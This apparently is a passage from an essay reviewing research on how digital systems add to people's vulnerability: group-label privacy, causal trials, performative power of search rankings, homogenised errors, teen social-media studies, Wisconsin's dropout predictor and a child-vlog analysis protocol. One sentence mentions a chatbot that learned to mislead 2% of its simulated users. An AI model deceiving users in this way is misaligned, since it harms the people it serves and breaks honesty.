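Collecting more data also creates dangers. Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways to obtain group labels. Asking people gives the most accurate answers, but many refuse. Paying workers to judge people from photographs or text fills the gaps but produces more mistakes. Inferring labels with software is cheap and common, but the labels can be inaccurate and people may never learn that they were labelled, as when Facebook assigned its users an "ethnic affinity". Whichever method an organisation uses, someone can leak the labels, repurpose them or use them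 to discriminate. Pursuing fairness can also become a reason to expand surveillance, and the organisation that holds the data then defines what counts as bias.

For someone on welfare this is a serious objection, since the office already knows her income, her savings and who lives with her. A supporter of group tests can reply that testers can keep the labels in a separate file, away from the people who make decisions, or ask only a sample of applicants. Outside checks could follow the model of the investigation in Amsterdam, where privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. The journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, as far as its reporters know, nobody had done this before. The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the results, though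 they saw no sign that it had.

These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Andrus and Villeneuve note that methods for testing fairness under strict privacy protection are still experimental, and that most projects link the labels to individuals at some stage. European law permits some use of sensitive data for bias testing under certain conditions, but a use can be legal without being worthwhile. Using personal data in Amsterdam's tests was justified because an official could stop the project if the results were bad, and did stop it. If nobody has that power, the people in the data take on extra risk for little benefit.

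### Categories as instruments

In 1854 the London doctor John Snow grouped cholera deaths by the water pump nearest to each victim's home. Many of the dead had lived near the Broad Street pump, and the parish removed its handle. "People who live near the Broad Street pump" worked well as a category for finding the source of the disease, but nobody thought it described a type of person prone to cholera.

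Testers can use sex or nationality in a similar way, although these categories matter more to the people in them, and officials may already treat people differently because of them. Hanna and colleagues distinguish fairness criteria, which set a target, from *disaggregated analysis*, which describes how a system's results differ between groups. Setting a target encourages engineers to adjust the model until the figures match, as Amsterdam's engineers did. Disaggregated analysis leaves open why the figures differ, which matters because the cause may be outside the model.

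Suppose an office finds that it wrongly flags single mothers twice as often as other applicants. If it treats "single mother" as a description of the women, it may label them high-risor vulnerable and add a note to their files. If it uses the category to examine its own procedures, it might discover that its form requires applicants to report every change in the household, and single mothers have more changes to report. It can then simplify the form for everyone and check whether the gap shrinks. The office needs to know who is a single mother to measure the gap, but caseworkers don't need to know this when deciding on applications.

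The best category depends on how the system works. When Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software for analysing faces, they grouped the pictures by skin tone instead of race, because race labels were unstable and a camera responds to skin. A tester of loan advertisements might group people by whether the platform had inferred that they were short of money, which would identify the woman in arrears, whom grouping by sex and ethnicity would miss.

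Testers can sometimes find a fault without sorting people into groups. Rashida Richardson and colleagues, whose work Hanna and colleagues describe, examined 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The researchers could see that the data was unfit without knowing the race of anyone the forecasts affected. But they relied on the earlier investigations, and showing that police practice is racially biased usually requires someone to count people by race.

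## How can one measure what a system adds to what a person brings?

To test the production view, researchers have to change the arrangement, keep the people the same and see how much the harm changes.

### The causal contrast

Suppose a platform wants to know whether its targeted loan advertisements hurt people. For each user, let Y(1) be the harm that user would suffer over a year with the targeting, and Y(0) the harm without it. The targeting adds Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can calculate this for the woman in rent arrears, because she either gets the targeted advertisements this year or she doesn't. But researchers can estimate the average:

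effect of the targeting = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The surest way is to switch the targeting off for a random half of the users. The two halves will be much alike in debt, income and temperament, so a large difference in missed payments a year later must come from the targeting. Researchers can measure the effect on people who were in arrears when the trial began by comparing only those people across the two halves. People in arrears will miss more payments than others even without the targeting, but this extra risk is present in both halves and so cancels out. Group fairness criteria instead compare different people under the same design.

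The answer also depends on what counts as harm. Rossi, Carli and colleagues (2024), in *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?*, divide vulnerability into the chance that a design influences someone and the severity of the consequences. If the targeting made the woman and her comfortable neighbour equally more likely to click, a trial would find the same effect on both if it counted clicks, but different effects if it measured their debts.

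Platforms routinely run randomised trials to increase engagement and advertising revenue, but they rarely let outside researchers use the same tools, according to the review *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026). Outsiders often have to look for a natural experiment, in which something other than people's own choices gives some of them access to a system before others. Facebook, for example, opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that were still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the median to about the 47th percentile. The effect was larger among students whose characteristics predicted a higher risk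 of mental illness. This is close to the ideal contrast, though Facebook had not yet introduced its news feed when most of these students joined.

Keeping the people the same is hard because a system can change them. In the most notable case of a platform opening its tools to academics, Meta worked with independent researchers during the 2020 American election. In one trial, the researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months and detected no change in political polarisation. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment on X in which the feed algorithm made users' opinions more conservative, and the change persisted after the algorithm was switched off. If the same thing happens on Facebook, a trial that only switches off a feed people have used for years could find no effect, even though the feed had influenced them earlier.

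### Why the blame has no single division

Once researchers know a design's effect, someone will want to know how much of the harm is due to the design. Suppose a redesigned app changes users' yearly risk of a serious financial loss as follows.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Low susceptibility | 1% | 2% |
| High susceptibility | 3% | 12% |

The risk rises by 11 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If the design changes first, the risk goes from 1% to 2% and then to 12%, so the design accounts for one point and susceptibility for ten. If susceptibility changes first, the risk goes from 1% to 3% and then to 12%, so the design accounts for nine points and susceptibility for two. Both calculations are correct, so a lawyer for the company could use the first and a lawyer for the customers the second.

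The eight points they disagree about come from the interaction (12 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 8), as with dementia and the bank's phone app. The Shapley value, a standard compromise from game theory, averages over every possible order of adding the causes. It gives the design five points and susceptibility six. But this split depends on how we count the causes. Suppose people are highly susceptible only if they are both ill and lonely. If we count illness and loneliness as two causes instead of one, the same method gives the design only 3.7 points, although no one's risk has changed.

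A regulator can usually avoid the problem by asking what would happen if the company brought back the old design. That question has one answer for each group. The risk would fall by one point for people with low susceptibility and by nine points for people with high susceptibility. Whether the company deserves blame for the nine points depends on other things, such as whether it knew about the added risk and whether it made money from it.

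The number of people in each group matters too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are highly susceptible. Under the old design, three of these 100 users and nine of the other 900 suffer a loss in a year. Under the new design, 12 and 18 do, so the redesign harms nine more people in each group. The risk rises by nine percentage points for highly susceptible users and by only one point for the others, but a safeguard that covered only the highly susceptible would miss half of the additional victims. Reporting only the average increase of 1.8 points would hide the much larger increase among the highly susceptible.

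### How far a platform can steer people

Harm can take years to appear, and the records are often private. A more modest aim is to measure how much a company could change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a quantity for this. They call it performative because a platform's predictions can help to bring about the behaviour they predict, as when a site puts a video at the top because it expects people to watch it. For N users, performative power is

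P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the company made change f, and dist is the distance between the two, such as the difference in viewing time. E is the expected value, which here is the average distance over all users. The formula selects the change f for which this average is largest.

Because performative power is based on distances, opposite changes in users' behavior do not cancel out. If a change made half the users watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, average viewing would stay the same, but performative power would be at least one hour. An experiment can measure only the average change, because nobody can observe the same user under both versions at once, so it may underestimate the power. It also tests only a few of the changes a company could make. For both reasons, any effect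 that researchers measure is a lower bound.

In a simple mathematical model, Hardt and colleagues show that a monopoly has the most performative power when it can tailor decisions to each user. If two companies offer perfect substitutes, competition can reduce both companies' power to zero. This fits Helberger and colleagues' worry about customers who are in practice captive. Real platforms are seldom perfect substitutes, though, since a user who leaves one also leaves behind her friends there.

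Some of the evidence comes from an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an ad from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per view. The average ad in the second slot got about 0.023, so the move raised clicks by 21%.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran a direct test without help from the search engines. They wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers installed. Each time a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, randomly either rearranged it or left it unchanged, and then displayed it. Over about four months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The researchers ignored each volunteer's first four days to keep awareness of the study from affecting the results.

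Google's first result normally got 43% of the clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and swapping it with the third cut its clicks by more than half. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Google displayed a box of shopping offers 3.2% of the time, and in those cases the researchers could also test the effect of the box and the ads by hiding them for some searches.

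| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Google adds a shopping box | 23% |
| Google adds ads and a shopping box | 44% |
| Google adds a shopping box and moves the result down one place | 53% |
| Google adds ads and a shopping box and moves the result down one place | 66% |

The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not search as most people do. But the European Commission had reported a loss of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain when it investigated whether Google was favouring its own shopping service. The swaps had to be small because people notice bad results. During the same investigation, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse.

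None of this measures harm. A person who clicks on the second-best bicycle shop has lost very little, and Hardt and colleagues accept that inferring harm from power takes further argument. An average over all users can also be small when a system affects only a few of them, as with the chatbot that learned to mislead 2% of its simulated users. But the definition lets an investigator choose the population, so one could measure how many more loan applications people in arrears make when a lender's offer is at the top of the page. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that the measure can be used before a company acts, to estimate what it could do, and afterwards, to estimate what it did.

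### When every employer makes the same mistake

People also deal with many systems, and a harm that would be tolerable from one can be ruinous if all the others repeat it. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all use the same model, the chance is 10%. Out of 10,000 qualified applicants, the shared model would shut out 1,000 from all three jobs, compared with 10 if the mistakes were independent. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same error rate in both cases. The shared model could also pass every group fairness test if it wrongly rejected 10% of the qualified applicants in each group.

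Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it with a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

The expected share is the product of the systems' failure rates. In the example, the ratio is 1 for independent employers and 100 for employers that share a model. Dividing by the expected share stops the measure from rising merely because the systems are inaccurate.

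The idea grew out of work on monoculture, Kleinberg and Raghavan's term for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. Their paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that employers can make worse hires when they all switch to the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. Bommasani and colleagues studied monoculture from the applicants' side and tested whether systems that share components fail the same people.

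They first trained models on German credit records and American census data to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models for different tasks were trained either on the same people's records or on separate random samples. Accuracy was almost identical in both cases, but models that shared data generally failed the same individuals more often. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. With the census data, the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals. The people whom the models repeatedly failed were spread across the groups, so a comparison by race would have missed most of the pattern.

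Sharing a model had less predictable results. The team built classifiers for photographs of celebrities, some on top of a large ready-made model and some from scratch. The classifiers built from scratch produced the most repeated failures, although the team had expected more from those that shared a model. In tests with text, failures tended to coincide more often when the engineers left more of the original model unchanged. The team suspects that a large model's broad training may keep it from picking up the quirks of one small dataset.

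*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found that commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An employer who chooses a rival to the market leader may therefore get a system that makes many of the same errors.

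A high ratio isn't always unjust. Every law firm should turn away applicants who have not passed the bar exam, and if there are more applicants than jobs, some will be rejected everywhere. Human managers can also agree with one another because they want the same skills or have the same prejudices. But their agreement is limited. In research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 21% of American firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so a Black applicant whom one firm turned away had a fairer chance at many others. If those firms all bought the same biased screening tool from one vendor, that chance would disappear. To measure what the tool adds, researchers would have to compare the share of applicants rejected everywhere before and after the firms adopted it, and no single firm has the records needed for that comparison.

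### Do some teenagers react more than others?

In the invented table, some people were highly susceptible and others were not. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam, including Patti Valkenburg, have tried to find out how much real teenagers differ in susceptibility. They question the same teenagers repeatedly and check whether each one feels better or worse after using social media, rather than comparing heavy users with light users.

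In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues questioned teenagers six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. An average over the whole group would suggest that social media is mildly pleasant and would not show that one teenager in ten tended to feel worse.

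A longer study by the same group had more negative results. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) collected 44,211 daily diaries from 479 teenagers over 100 days and looked at well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For 60% of the teenagers, the effects were consistently negative. The two figures are compatible because one describes how teenagers felt shortly after scrolling, while the other covers whole days and three outcomes. Together, they show that the number of teenagers counted as "susceptible" depends heavily on what researchers measure and how small an effect they are willing to count.

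If susceptibility were a fixed trait, the teenagers who reacted worst in one study should also react worst in the next. *Changing or stable?* tested this by following the same adolescents through two rounds of repeated questions. The correlation between the effects of social media on their well-being in the two rounds was only 0.11, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Their average levels of well-being stayed stable, so the change was in how they reacted to social media. Luna's idea of layers would predict this result, which suggests that identifying susceptible teenagers once is not enough to protect them in the long term.

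Measurement error may partly explain why the correlation between rounds was only 0.11. Each teenager's effect is estimated from a few weeks of answers at most, so the estimates are noisy. If only 30% of the variation between teenagers in each round was real, even perfectly stable susceptibility would produce a correlation of just 0.3. The true stability could be well above 0.11, though still modest.

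A more serious difficulty is that these studies are only observational. A boy who has quarrelled with his friends may scroll more because he feels bad, and his diary will look as if the scrolling made him feel bad. What he does online also matters. *Rethinking social media metrics*, a diary study of university students, argues that social media use can be associated with stronger feelings of connection and support when one looks at particular interactions instead of total time.

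### What happens when people leave

Researchers can establish the direction of causation by paying people to stay off a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who deactivated had about an hour more free time a day, knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being (by 0.09 standard deviations).

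As part of the 2020 election project, a much larger team repeated the experiment with some 35,000 people (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). Leaving Facebook for the six weeks before the election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations compared with leaving for only the first week. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The benefit of leaving Facebook seemed to be concentrated among people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram among women under 25. The team had not planned these comparisons as main tests, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the same platform affects some people much more than others.

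Smaller trials have tested limits instead of complete breaks. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt, Marx and colleagues asked students to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of three platforms for three weeks. The students became less lonely and less depressed than a control group, and those who had been more depressed at the start improved most. Other trials have found no effect. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten experiments on abstaining from social media and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

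The people in these trials know whether they have given up social media, and many expect to feel better for it. Someone who deactivates Instagram also loses several things at once: the recommendation system, the advertisements, her friends' holiday photographs and perhaps her only contact with a cousin abroad. A small average benefit could combine a large benefit from escaping the recommendations with a large harm from losing touch with the cousin. So these experiments measure what the whole platform adds to people's lives rather than the effect of a particular design.

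These experiments also leave everyone else on the platform. A student who quits Instagram alone misses the parties her friends arrange there, but if they all quit, her friends arrange the parties elsewhere. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. If other students stayed on, the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But the same students would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. An experiment that removes one person at a time cannot detect this kind of harm, because it comes from other people's use of the app.

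### Body image on Instagram

During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then examined a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months, looking for ones that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged people's figures or touched on disordered eating. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), which Deccan Chronicle printed in full, describes the unpublished results.

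| Share of the posts they saw | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | The other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts close to the subject of eating disorders | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All posts about mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The existing software for finding forbidden posts missed 98.5% of the sensitive material that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. This was not very surprising, because most of that material did not break the rules and Meta had only just begun to build a tool to detect it.

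The difference between the groups has at least three possible explanations. The posts may have made some teenagers dislike their bodies. Teenagers who already disliked their bodies may have looked for such posts. Or they may have lingered on a few posts they came across by chance, and the recommendation system then showed them more. Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings". Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles teenagers with psychological vulnerabilities and feeds them more harmful content. The study fits that idea, but it also fits the other explanations, and all three could be true at once.

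Facebook had given a similar warning about older work, writing in a note on leaked slides about teenagers that the methods were not fit to "evaluate causal claims" about social media and well-being. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the new study showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers.

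Researchers can use automated accounts, which have no feelings about their bodies, to see how a feed responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes an audit of this kind on TikTok. The accounts watch every video on a chosen topic to the end, scroll past the rest, and later signal that they have lost interest, with 200 videos in each phase. Such an audit can show how many videos on a topic the system adds after a user lingers on it, and whether it stops when the user signals a loss of interest, but it can't show whether the videos hurt anyone.

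For that, Meta could show a random half of its teenage users fewer of these posts and later ask both halves how they felt about their bodies. If the half that saw fewer felt better, the posts were causing some of the damage, whatever had led the teenagers to them. This experiment would be easier to defend than most experiments on minors, because it would only remove material that Meta's own advisers want to limit.

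### Pupils or schools

Public services also have to decide whether to look at the person or the arrangement when giving help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used a system called DEWS to predict which middle school pupils would not finish high school on time. DEWS used more than 40 pieces of information, from test scores and family income to the size of the school. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk, and the department advised schools to attend to them first.

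Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of these predictions in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The forecasts were good. Almost 97% of the pupils the system rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it rated high-risk. But the scores understated everybody's chances, and more so for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils got scores of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have helped these white pupils before others with the same risk.

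The team used a natural experiment to test whether the label helped pupils. The system scored pupils on a continuous scale and labelled those below a fixed cut-off high-risk, so pupils just below and just above it were nearly identical except for the label. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by about five percentage points, which would be a large benefit, roughly the difference between a fairly weak school and a very good one. But the estimate is based on 1,888 pupils, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had no effect. The team also could not tell what would have worked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never told schools what to do about a high-risk score and did not systematically record what they did.

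The team then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. They compared the 11% of pupils that each model ranked most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the second model's group. Since about a tenth of all pupils in the state don't graduate on time, the full model identified about 43% of those pupils and the second model about 35%.

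The full model forecast better, but that might not matter for allocating help. If tutoring adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone who is not already nearly certain to graduate, tutoring either group produces the same number of extra graduates. The simpler method also requires no file on each child, and it draws attention to remedies that no individual score would suggest, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produced a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level predictions offered "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

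The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign of a difference, but their estimate is so uncertain that they could easily have missed one. Their method also misses struggling pupils in good districts, because it gives everyone in a district the same score. For 10% of pupils in their data, the full model estimated a less than 90% chance of graduating, but the simpler model did not select them. The team responds that schools in good districts have fewer struggling pupils and more staff to notice them. They also warn against applying the result to places like New York City, where rich and poor may not be divided between districts in the same way.

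The study shows that information about schools is enough to decide where to send help, but it doesn't prove that schools cause pupils to drop out. Poor families in Wisconsin live close together, so a district's average income is a good guide to the income of each family in it, and a model can predict well from school data even if the schools make little difference. To measure what a school adds to a pupil's risk, researchers would need to compare similar pupils in different schools. Admission lotteries at oversubscribed schools come close to this, because chance decides which applicants get in.

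## Can research meant to protect people expose them further?

Wisconsin compiled a file on every pupil to help those most likely to drop out. Anyone who uses data to protect people faces the same difficulty, because the data usually has to come from the people who need protection. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues call this the *protection paradox*. Researchers who want to stop others from watching and exploiting people may record, classify and scrutinise those people further, which would be a case of pathogenic vulnerability. The paper's example is the family vlog, a video diary of home life that parents publish for money.

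### The journalist's request

A journalist approached the lead author about analysing a year's worth of videos from one very successful Dutch channel. The journalist wanted to use computer vision, software that classifies images, to count how often the children appeared, as evidence that they might be working. The software would also classify the emotions on their faces, to show how much of their inner lives the videos exposed, and find scenes with partial nudity, to show the risk that strangers would sexualise them. The figures would support a push for stricter rules on making money from such videos.

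Some of these tasks are more dangerous than others. Counting the frames that show a child reveals little that the channel's viewers don't already know. Labelling a child "distressed" is a judgement about that particular child, and it may be wrong. A list of the moments when a child is partly undressed would be most useful to the people the journalist was worried about.

The lead author's technical team chose the videos and defined what the software should detect. The team stopped before running the analysis so that the lead author and three co-authors could examine the plan, so there are no performance results. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues report decisions that almost all concern the count. They do not state whether the team dropped the requests about emotions and nudity.

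### Choosing the videos

In the first stage, dataset design, the team settled on four channels, few enough for the researchers to keep track of each family's context. Studying one channel would have concentrated all the scrutiny on a few identifiable children, and the ethics board encouraged the team to sample more widely. Studying every Dutch family channel would have meant analyzing far more children with the software.

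The team chose channels with high engagement because the research was meant to inform rules about what platforms reward. This adds scrutiny to children who already get the most attention, and it can make extreme cases look typical. A random sample would have represented the genre more fairly but would have hidden how platforms favour certain kinds of video. The team also had to decide whether to add up results across videos. Adding them up reveals patterns but counts a staged prank and a real quarrel as the same thing, while reporting them separately can make a common practice look like one family's peculiarity. They totalled the results for each video and each channel, and recorded the type of content.

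The more images researchers sample from each video, the more times software classifies a child. For a channel with 100 fifteen-minute videos, classifying the thumbnails takes 100 judgements, while classifying one frame per second takes 90,000. The team chose frames because the children's time on screen matters for a claim about labour, and thumbnails would miss most of it.

The videos were all public, but that was the parents' choice, and young children cannot consent to research or withdraw from it. Without such material, however, researchers could hardly document the practice. The team decided to use only the four channels, anonymise the material where possible and delete it as soon as they had the results.

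### Deciding what to detect

The second stage, operationalisation, means turning a question into something a computer can measure. Telling siblings apart would show whether one child does most of the work, but it would require the team to store pictures of each child's face. The team decided that a claim about labour did not justify storing them, so the software would only find the people in each frame and determine whether any of them was a child. This protects the children's identities, but it can't distinguish a channel that films one daughter all day from one that divides the work among four children.

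The software would answer yes or no for each frame. That is enough for counting but crude for feelings, since it could label a playful scream "distress". A scale from 0 to 1 or overlapping labels would allow for more ambiguity, but the software would then make even more judgements about each child. The categories also contain assumptions about normal family life. If the software defined nudity by the percentage of visible skin, it could flag a parent bathing a toddler. Tags such as "bathing" and "medical" would avoid that mistake, but they would also create a catalogue of the family's private moments.

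### Running and checking the model

In the third stage, inference and evaluation, the software produces its answers and the researchers check them. Large commercial models might interpret a scene better, but using them would have meant sending pictures of children to a company such as OpenAI or Amazon, which might keep them. So the team decided to run all models on local servers. They also ruled out models that can answer the same question differently on different occasions, because a child's "distress" should not depend on how somebody phrased the prompt.

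For the count, they chose a model that labels pictures of faces as minors or adults. The software first has to detect a person with 90% confidence, and then it applies the more probable label. A stricter rule for the label "minor" would miss more children, while a looser one would mislabel more adults as minors.

A face classifier does not suit this purpose very well because it can miss a child who has turned away from the camera. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues accept that any presence in the video may be enough for a claim about labour. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, show how much such tools can miss. They labelled 10,000 captioned pictures of people by hand, including drawings, statues and partly visible bodies. They then tested an Amazon service that estimates age from faces, a language model that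 read only the captions, and the two together.

| Method | Pictures of children it found | Pictures without children it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Faces only | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Captions and faces | 75.3% | 8.2% |

The Amazon service failed mainly when a child's face was hidden or only partly visible. Errors on this scale would distort the journalist's evidence. If p is the true share of frames with a child, s the share of those frames that the software finds, and f the share of other frames that it wrongly flags, then

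measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a channel showed a child in 60% of its frames, the error rates of the faces-only method would make the measured share about 40%. The Dutch team planned to use a different model, and family vlogs may show more faces than pictures from around the web do, so the real error could be much smaller. The team planned to measure it by checking 5,000 frames by hand. Once they know s and f for these videos, they can calculate the true share from the measured one.

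The audit might make the model unnecessary. If the 5,000 frames were a random sample, with 1,250 from each channel, the people checking them could estimate how often children appear on each channel to within about three percentage points. The team intends to publish only channel-level figures, and the hand count would probably be precise enough for those. The model would add figures for individual videos, but it would have to process every child in tens of thousands more frames. Neither the journalist nor the team seems to have considered this simpler method.

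### Publishing the results

In the last stage, dissemination, confident wording is more likely to persuade a legislator, but it can also leave the public seeing a child as "exploited" or lead the authorities to investigate a family that has done nothing wrong. The team therefore decided to describe the model's limits whenever they reported its results. They also decided not to publish screenshots, which would make the evidence more vivid but would preserve a child's bedroom or bad day in the academic record.

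Martinez Pandiani and colleagues would publish totals for each channel but leave out the channels' names. Publishing the names could lead strangers to harass the parents, and the team worries that a company such as a health insurer might one day use the findings against the children. Regular viewers might still guess which channels they are, because the team picked four for their popularity in a small country. Once the team has deleted the frames and withheld the names, regulators also can't check the figures and parents can't dispute them.

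### Four ways to add to the danger

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues use these decisions to derive four factors that can make research subjects more vulnerable. The first is *exposure*, because research can turn a moment in a video that people would soon have forgotten into a permanent, searchable record. The added exposure depends on what the researchers keep. Frames that stay on a local server for a month add little for a child who already has a million viewers, but a leaked file of nude scenes would add a lot.

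*Monetization* means that somebody profits from the subjects' data. The parents and the platform already do, and researchers can too, by winning grants and building reputations from studying the same children. By this definition, the conference paper about the halted project is a small case of monetization, though it names no family and shows no pictures.

*Narrative fixing* happens when researchers' labels become the lasting account of who someone is. A child whom a study classified as sad or exploited at six may, at twenty, remember a happy childhood and have no easy way to correct the study. The risk is greatest when labels are attached to individual people, and small when a study reports only a total for a channel.

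The fourth factor, *algorithmic optimization*, is that people change their behaviour to suit a measurement. For example, parents might coach their children to smile more so that software gives the family a good emotional score. One anonymous study is unlikely to cause this, because parents would gain nothing by improving their figures. But a law could, for example if it required parents to pay their children only when software found a child in more than a certain share of the footage. Parents could then keep the children working and film them from behind to stay below that share.

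Nobody has measured how much harm research has done in any of these ways. Measuring it would require comparing children whose videos researchers analysed with similar children whose videos they didn't, and the differences might take years to appear. The four factors are best read as ways a project could go wrong.

### The protocol, applied to another project

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues turned their notes into a protocol for other researchers, a table of sixteen technical decisions across the four stages, from the number of subjects to the form of publication. For each decision, the table lists competing considerations, questions for the team to discuss, possible harms and suggested responses. The row on infrastructure, for example, covers where a model runs and who controls the data. A team should discuss whether better evidence is worth the extra exposure, and whether it is sending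 pictures to a company that may train its own models on them. The suggested responses are to justify any use of a cloud service, obscure the pictures before sending them, and prefer models that run locally.

This row applies directly to *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, for which Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) sampled 5,051 YouTube videos from 79 English-language channels featuring children. They sent each video's thumbnail, title and the start of its description to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, which scored the video for features such as staged performance, exaggerated emotion and invasion of privacy. They then combined these scores with other signals, such as keywords in the titles.

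The results are the kind of evidence the Dutch journalist hoped for. On the same channel, videos that used exaggerated emotion as bait had about 66% more views than others, and videos that exposed a child's private moments had about 40% more. Videos with product placement had no advantage. The study can't show whether YouTube promoted the emotional videos or viewers preferred them. Either way, parents have a reason to make more emotional videos, and Wei and colleagues point out that laws like the one in Illinois, which requires a trust fund for child performers, don't remove that incentive.

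As precautions, the team never downloaded the videos and published only totals and anonymised examples. This was wise, because people who reviewed 107 of the videos rejected about a third of the model's "exploitative" labels. But the team's ethics statement does not mention that the pictures went to OpenAI, which anyone working through the infrastructure row would have had to discuss.

Such a discussion could have supported or opposed sending the thumbnails to OpenAI. The thumbnails were public, and OpenAI could have collected them itself, so sending them may have added little exposure. But the team had to send every thumbnail before the system could classify about 960 of the videos as exposing private, vulnerable or medical moments. Obscuring the faces first would not have worked well, because the model recognised emotional bait partly by open mouths and tears.

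Running a model locally was more promising. *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs* (2025) uses open-source models, which researchers can run on their own machines, for a similar task, labelling Facebook posts that may disclose too much about a child. Wei and colleagues could have tried a local model on their 107 hand-checked videos and switched to it if it did nearly as well. Applied this way, the row leads to a test the team could have run in an afternoon, but it does not determine how much accuracy they should give up to avoid sending the pictures to OpenAI.

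### Does the protocol change anything?

The family-vlog project cannot show that the protocol works, because the protocol came out of that project. The ethics board had already asked for a wider sample, and the team had already begun to limit what it collected. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues do not claim that their single case is representative. To test the protocol properly, researchers could give the same brief to several dozen teams of data scientists, provide the protocol to a random half, and compare the teams' plans. They could record how many frames each team meant to process, where it would send them, and whether it turned the job down.

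The last of these numbers would be the most interesting. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues write that in some cases researchers should not use intrusive technology at all, whatever the safeguards. But most of the responses their protocol suggests are to document, justify or audit a choice, and a team can do all three and still go ahead. They also reject any numerical trade-off between the four factors, which is sensible because nobody could put a figure on narrative fixing. But without one, two teams can answer the questions honestly and reach opposite decisions.

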